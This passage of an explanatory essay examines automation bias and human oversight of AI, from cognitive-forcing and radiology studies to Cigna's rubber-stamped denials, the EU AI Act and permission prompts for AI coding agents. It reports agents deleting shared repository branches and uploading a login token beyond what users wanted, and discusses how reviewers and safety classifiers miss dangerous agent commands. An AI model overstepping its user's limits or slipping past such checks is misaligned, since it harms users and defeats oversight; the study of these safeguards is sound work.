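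| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, and didn't differ significantly in their effect. But people with no AI did far better on those questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

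Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, which cancelled out the gain from forcing when the AI was wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 75% right, more than the average participant under any design. Copying was therefore a reasonable strategy on this task for someone who cared only about their score, but they would have caught none of the AI's mistakes.

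In the earlier example, a check saves the user 1.6 minutes on average, so a design that forces her to spend 3 minutes checking every answer loses her 1.4 minutes each time. It would save her time only if an error lost her more than 75 minutes. An employer may still want the design, because the harm from an error often falls on a customer or a passenger. But the user then has to do work that doesn't benefit her, so she will be tempted to avoid it.

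People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale, but on average they didn't trust or like them significantly less. When the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they trusted and liked less, so their ratings were as poor a guide to performance as those in the Minecraft study.

Trust and liking did fall significantly among people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition"). These people also appeared to benefit most. Their acceptance of wrong choices fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall among other people, from 50% to 37%, wasn't significant.

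Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. It might, but their evidence is weak. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in one and from 9% to 26% in the other. A result that is significant in one group but not the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

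### Leaving out the recommendation

In a forcing design, the AI still eventually supplies an answer. A more drastic option is to give people information and let them reach the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using another nutrition task in which people chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. They measured how much people learned, reasoning that nobody learns from an explanation without thinking about it.

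Each participant answered three questions about the same fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants got help only with the second question, so their improvement from the first to the third showed what they had learned. The score is their improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so going from 60% to 80% correct scores 0.5.

When people saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they made better decisions but learned no more than when they were only told whether they had been right (0.21 versus 0.19). The same was true when they answered first and then saw the AI's advice (0.12 versus 0.16). But when they saw only the explanation, they made better decisions and learned more (0.34 versus 0.14). The researchers replicated this last result with new participants.

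The result for answering first is surprising, because this was one of the forcing designs that had reduced overreliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may work by making people stick to their own judgement, without making them think harder about the AI's. If so, it will mainly help people who already know enough to answer correctly.

These experiments can't show whether people would catch the AI's mistakes, because the AI was always right. An explanation without a recommendation can still mislead. Someone who reads that a food is high in fat when it isn't will probably choose the wrong meal, and may be more confident in the choice for having worked it out themselves. The design also depends on people being able to infer the answer easily from the explanation, as they can when one of the two meals contains an avocado.

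Another approach is to turn the explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) reported that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it gave the explanation directly. The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. For instance, if someone argues that a new law reduced crime because crime fell afterwards, the system might ask whether crime would have fallen anyway. The reader has to answer this herself, but the system has chosen which weak point to ask about, and if it chooses the wrong one, she may overlook the real flaw.

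Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that decision aids show people the evidence for and against each possible answer they consider, instead of recommending one option and defending it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, a standard measure from statistics. In one common form,

weight = ln [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

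Suppose someone is deciding whether an email is fraudulent. If 60% of fraudulent emails and 20% of genuine ones come from an unfamiliar address, an unfamiliar address has a weight of ln 3, or about +1.1, in favour of fraud. If 10% of fraudulent emails and 40% of genuine ones quote a real order number, a real order number has a weight of about −1.4. She sees both weights and decides. If she has information that the system lacks, such as that a colleague has just changed address, she can ignore the first weight and still use the second.

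Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions, and relied on the AI less, when it gave them evidence on both sides than when it gave a recommendation or an explanation alone. But they rejected the AI when it was right slightly more often than people given a recommendation did. The accuracy result is better than the one Buçinca and colleagues got from cognitive forcing, which didn't improve accuracy overall. Weighing evidence on both sides takes effort, though, and Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when many decisions have to be made. Someone who has to approve hundreds of items a day might just add up the numbers and treat the total as a recommendation.

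### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, simulated advice or explanations written by people. Language models now write their own explanations, which are fluent whether or not they are right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this fluency can make automation bias worse, and that overreliance is harder to measure when the output is a long text. Unlike a maze exit, which is either right or wrong, a page of advice can be sound except for one sentence, so a reader who accepts the whole page is right to rely on the model for most of it but wrong to rely on it for that sentence.

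*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested what affects whether people accept a model's answers. The researchers first asked people to think aloud as they used a model, then varied the features that seemed to matter. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with beer reviews and law questions. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanation contained inconsistencies, such as two statements that can't both be true.

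These results fit the idea that explanations help when people can verify them. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare with the answer, if she opens it and it supports the claim. With a contradiction, as with a maze solution that crosses a wall, she can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

Contradictions in an explanation can warn readers that an answer is wrong, but they are accidental, and developers have good reason to remove them. If a newer model writes more coherent explanations but gives wrong answers at least as often, readers lose that warning without getting more accurate answers. Sources are a better basis for checking answers because developers can improve them without hiding errors.

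Designers could also try to recognise overreliance from how people use a chatbot. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) collected records of people's interactions with a model and measurements of their overreliance on it, and identified five behaviour patterns associated with overreliance. The researchers describe this as a first step towards detecting overreliance in real time. Such detection would be cheaper than EEG and need no electrodes. But a pattern associated with overreliance in a group can be a poor guide to one person. An expert, for example, may accept an answer quickly because she already knows it is right.

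A system that detected overreliance could respond by asking the person questions. *Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that asks about the decision she is about to make and about the machine's recommendation. It sets out a taxonomy of such questions, inspired partly by Socratic questioning. Good questions could direct her to whatever most needs checking, but if they seldom turned up anything useful, she would click through them without thinking. People who design friction for AI agents face the same risk.

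### Does forcing wear off?

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study answered only 12 scored questions with each design they saw, and the whole study took about 15 minutes. Someone who uses such a system at work might answer that many questions early in a single day, and would have months to learn how to get around the design.

All three forcing designs would be easy to get past. A user could click the button for the suggestion every time without thinking, enter any answer and then change it to match the AI's, or look at her phone for 30 seconds. Drivers in the Tesla study learned to answer reminders in much the same way. The cost-benefit model also predicts this, because if the AI is right nearly every time, the user has less and less reason to think first, while the delay stays just as annoying.

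Practice could also help. People who saw an explanation without a recommendation learned from it, so over several months they might become better at the task and quicker to notice a wrong answer. Gajos and Mamykina measured only what people remembered within the same session, so they did not test for this longer-term improvement.

Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his research came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the systems then gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. It suggests that direct answers get riskier with use, but it doesn't show that a forced pause stays effective over time.

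The update design would make this fairly easy to study because it records people's answers before they see the AI's. If these first answers become faster and less accurate over the months, people have probably stopped trying. Researchers could also plant wrong suggestions early and late in the period and compare how often people accept them. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

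Forcing might last longer if it were used less often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The AI's confidence could help identify these cases. In the review experiments, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes in 50 reviews were among the 25 on which it was least confident, so its error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other. If each error loses 40 minutes and a check has an 80% chance of finding it, checking saves an average of about 9 minutes per review in the less confident half and 1.3 minutes in the other. A forced check that takes 3 minutes would therefore save time overall only in the less confident half.

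Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants already did something like this by accepting any answer above a certain confidence, usually between 80% and 100%. Neither they nor a system following the same rule would catch the eighth mistake, which the AI made with high confidence. Once people learn that the system makes them stop only for doubtful answers, they may check the others even less.

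## Human sign-off in hospitals, hiring and insurance

Most of the experiments on AI advice used online participants who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. Recruiters, radiologists and insurance doctors know their work and may care about their reputations, but they also have a queue of cases and an employer who may be measuring how fast they clear it.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

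In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals try less hard when their AI is better. He hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to review 44 job applications and decide which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done on a maths test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

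Some recruiters worked alone. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was correct about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table shows his estimates for those 32.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
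| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate AI, a large and statistically significant difference. They didn't click on significantly more parts of the application, so they probably spent the extra time reading or thinking.

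The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The two groups made correct decisions about equally often (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on the score that took their confidence into account, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though not significantly. A popular book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration* wrongly claims that they made worse decisions.

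To explain how a better AI could lead to worse decisions, Dell'Acqua models checking as a trade-off between effort and accuracy, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues do. In a simplified version, a recruiter who studies an application always gets it right, but avoiding that effort is worth a fifth as much to her as a correct answer. She should study it only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. With the 75%-accurate AI, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. With the 85%-accurate AI, she accepts every recommendation and gets 15% of the applications wrong. She is better off with the more accurate AI because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the correct answers she loses, but her employer gets worse decisions.

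This depends on the recruiter being better than the AI when she tries, but working alone, the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time. Collins points out that the AI, which was 85% accurate, would have done much better without them. By overruling it, they lowered its accuracy to 74%. An employer with a task like this should consider letting the AI decide, unless recruiters have information that it lacks.

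Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in numbers (one had performed "very well", the other "well"), so it isn't clear which the recruiters were responding to. He is more optimistic about the time result.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to believe. Recruiters apparently followed the 75%-accurate AI only 53% of the time. In 100 applications, that AI would make about 25 mistakes. To agree with it on 53 applications and still be right on 75, recruiters would have had to spot about 24 of the 25 mistakes, which is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time without help. Perhaps the paper measures "following" in some less obvious way.

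### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examined how wrong suggestions affect radiologists with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

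| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Judging from these averages, they were right about 71% of the time over the 40 scans, and inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

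The drop from about 80% to 20% may overstate the harm of bad advice, because good advice could have raised the first figure. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare these results with unaided reading. A 30% error rate is also high for a product that a hospital would buy. On the other hand, ten correct suggestions are a short record, and radiologists who had used a good system for a year might trust it more.

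Experience protected readers more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each looked at 20 scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

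The type of error may explain some of this difference. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when the AI misses something, she has no mark to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested that there was none. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

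### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. A study of colonoscopy is one of the few attempts to measure such a loss in people who work with AI. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

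In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

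This observational study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower. They couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

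Workload is a stronger alternative explanation. The study includes 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after (648 without the AI and 734 with it), even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each clinic. If the same doctors were doing that many more colonoscopies in about the same time, they may have rushed.

How much harm the fall did is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But both findings are rare, so a study of this size could easily miss a change in them.

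Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time for a clinician to lose a skill she has practised for decades, especially when she still works without the AI on many days. She may instead have got used to waiting for a mark to appear. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the AI, which describes a loss of attention as much as a loss of skill. Taking the AI away for several weeks could show which it is, because a habit of waiting for marks should fade quickly, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told the magazine that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

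The result could also change how people read earlier trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse at detection when they work without it, a trial that tests the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

### What the screening trials did differently

AI has done much better in large breast-screening trials than the mammography experiments would suggest. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings in the AI group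 and 1.76 in the other. Such cancers are often ones that screening missed. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that screening with AI missed more cancers.

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the scans of more than 55,000 women. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in screening. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists, sort scans by risk, or advise a radiologist as she reads. Dratsch and colleagues tested the third, in which the radiologist sees the AI's answer before she has decided on hers.

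In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI replaced a radiologist. The human readers judged each scan without seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't defer to it on the first reading. If any reader flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it. This resembles the cognitive forcing design in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer, except that here they couldn't quietly change their answers to match.

Radiologists in MASAI did see the AI's risk scores and its marks on the riskier scans, so this can't explain why that trial went well. The trial mainly used the AI to divide up the radiologists' attention. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, while one read each of the others.

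Sorting scans this way also changes how often each reader sees a cancer. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the riskiest tenth of the scans contains 80% of the cancers. About 1 scan in 20 in that tenth shows a cancer, compared with 1 in 170 overall. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so readers should miss fewer cancers in this group. But only about 1 in 750 of the remaining scans shows a cancer, and just one person reads each of them. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, that person is also more likely to miss it.

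The trials measured how many cancers radiologists and AI found together. They included no planted AI errors, so they are not evidence that radiologists are good at catching such errors. They suggest that people and AI can work well together when the arrangement doesn't depend on one person noticing that the AI is wrong.

### A denial every 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna checked some claims with an algorithm, which flagged tests and procedures that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's illness. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

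Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which is about 40 hours of work at that rate. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had shown he was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and decided that the test was necessary.

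Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody was denied care, because reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it more openly, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors for little benefit.

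The reporting does not establish how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna may not have known either, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 10,000 of 100,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed successfully, the company would see 500 reversals, which would suggest an error rate of 0.5% instead of the actual 10%.

### How alert reviewers become rubber stamps

The Cigna case can be explained without a lapse of vigilance. If neither opened the file, a well-rested doctor would do no better than a tired one. In signal detection theory, both would have a sensitivity of zero, because they would be as likely to sign a wrong denial as a right one.

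The time reviewers spend on each decision is better evidence of whether they are checking it than how often they approve. Insurance doctors, or programmers overseeing an AI agent, may approve most proposals because most are good. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can't have read the medical record.

Employers cause the problem partly by assigning more cases than reviewers can properly check. If a reviewer has seven hours a day to review 400 cases, she has 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 84 and must approve the other 316 unread or fall behind.

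Performance targets then give the reviewer a reason to choose speed. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. A manager can count closed cases immediately, but would learn of a bad approval only much later, if at all. A reviewer who reads carefully therefore looks slow, and her scorecard doesn't show the mistakes she has caught.

Liability can have the same effect. Suppose that a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that the machine is wrong. If she approves its answer and it is wrong, she gets an amount of blame A. If she overrules it and it was right, she gets an amount B. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule it only if

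p × A > (1 − p) × B

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for wrongly overruling the machine and for wrongly approving its answer, she should overrule it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if people would blame her four times as much for wrongly overruling it, then to minimize blame she should overrule it only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong. At 70%, she would approve an answer she believes is probably wrong. This isn't rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because she has examined the case.

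Dratsch suggested, according to RSNA, that radiologists might show less automation bias if they felt accountable for their own decisions. That seems right if they are equally accountable for agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. If only disagreement needs a written justification, accountability will make them agree with it more often.

### Laws that require a human

Cigna had doctors sign off partly because the law required it. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects to such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms and found that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. He also found that this false reassurance legitimises algorithms that governments might otherwise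 have had to fix or abandon.

With human oversight in place, the agency and the system's developer can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision when a flawed system harms someone. She may have had little time, no way to see how the system worked and no say in whether to use it.

Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public should then be able to review that justification. This puts the burden on the institution, which can change the workload and the software, instead of on the reviewer, who usually can't. Green doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the human.

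There is still a good case for keeping the requirement, even where oversight is weak. Van Terheyden won because an outside doctor read his record, so human review can work when the reviewer has the file, enough time and no stake in the decision. A legal duty also gives regulators something to enforce. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Without the duty, Cigna could have automated the denials openly, which would have been more honest but would have removed one ground for challenging them.

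Green's objection is strongest when a government treats the reviewer as the main safeguard. An imperfect reviewer may still catch a few more errors if the agency has already tested the system and gives people a workable way to appeal. If the agency has done neither, the reviewer's signature mostly makes the system look safer than it is.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence,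 training and authority, and support them.

This requires more than a signature, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim could be fully aware of automation bias and still have no time to counter it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as two radiologists read the same scan.

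These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The list also covers AI that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance, but it doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's decision to reject a claim. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which included many medical devices under the original Act.

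## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

Cigna's doctors signed off cases that an algorithm had already sorted, whereas a programmer who uses an AI coding agent must approve actions while the agent is still working. She describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on her computer. Before some of these steps, it stops and displays a permission prompt with the command it is about to run, which she can allow or refuse. She can usually also turn off these prompts for similar commands.

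Nearly all of these commands are harmless, such as running a test or installing a package, but occasionally one isn't. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists some cases from its incident log in the post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user wanted.

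The programmer therefore has a watchkeeper's job, looking for a rare signal among routine events. Each prompt stays open until she answers, so she can't miss one by looking away, as Mackworth's volunteers could. But she has to respond to every one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day, often in the middle of a project. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that the prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

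Reading the prompt doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the programmer has to open the file to know what she is approving. Prompts for file edits are often better, because they can show the old and new lines side by side. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

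### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and infers that many do so by reflex. That may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless.

Suppose that a programmer answers 1,000 prompts and rejects 30. If 30 of the commands were bad, she may have caught every one. If 100 were bad, she caught at most 30 and approved at least 70. In general,

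share of bad commands caught ≤ share of prompts rejected / share of commands that are bad

With 3% of prompts rejected, this limit is informative only if more than 3% of the commands are bad. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, just 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approved everything without reading it.

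When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are willing to object. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, but she has little reason to object to running a test. Users who reviewed both attentively could therefore still reject 39% of plans and only 3% of commands.

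Users' own reports are more direct evidence. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People who volunteer for a survey may overstate how careful they are. In the screening for a small trial, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss the prompts.

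Some of this is sensible. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A programmer who quickly approves requests to read a file but studies requests to delete one is focusing her attention where it matters. This approach fails only when the danger isn't visible in the command, as with "python3 setup.py".

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Even attentive users may miss a dangerous command if they aren't asked to approve it. These choices also make the 97% figure harder to interpret,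 since it covers only the prompts that still appear.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic also tested users' attention by planting a danger, much as airport software inserts images of guns. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

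Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 (89%). The company also reports how often the testers or the classifier caught a command that the other missed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
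|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column suggests how much these testers would have added as a second check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could also arise because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. For example, suppose that nobody's attention changes during a session, and that 60% of testers are careful and catch a quarter of dangerous commands, while the rest click quickly and catch 5%.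 The early average is then 17%, but if only the quick testers reach 50 prompts before seeing their dangerous command, the later average is 5%.

Even if the whole decline is real, it is the smaller part of the problem, because the testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands near the start, when they had little reason to be tired. Rest could at best return them to that miss rate.

One likely reason is that the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing important would break. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might have been more careful with a database that their own customers used. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more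 careful.

Anthropic sells both the agent and the classifier, and it published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The study doesn't report how long testers looked at each prompt or how often they refused harmless ones. Without the refusal rate for harmless prompts, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would also have caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, then d′ was about 0.8. That is very low for a command that is supposed to be clearly dangerous, and would suggest that most testers hadn't read it.

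People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

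Several factors may explain the difference. Yan's participants had fewer prompts to answer, the prompts described each action rather than showing a raw command, and participants had already judged examples of similar actions. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so the low-prevalence effect had much less chance to occur. The 13.6% figure is therefore best read as applying to rare dangers in someone else's code.

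Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the system didn't flag. If sessions with the classifier set off more flags over trivial matters, their share of serious harm would be lower even if the classifier prevented nothing.

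### Reviewing the finished code

A programmer who approves a command without much scrutiny may be counting on finding any problem later. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% of practitioners said they manually review the agent's changes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reviews work.

Their 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task and failed the supplied checks on another. On the remaining task, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

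In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

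The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Strict rubber-stamping was rare, as people relied on the supplied checks alone in only six tasks. The biggest loss came at the next stage, where many just reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which could have exposed the fault.

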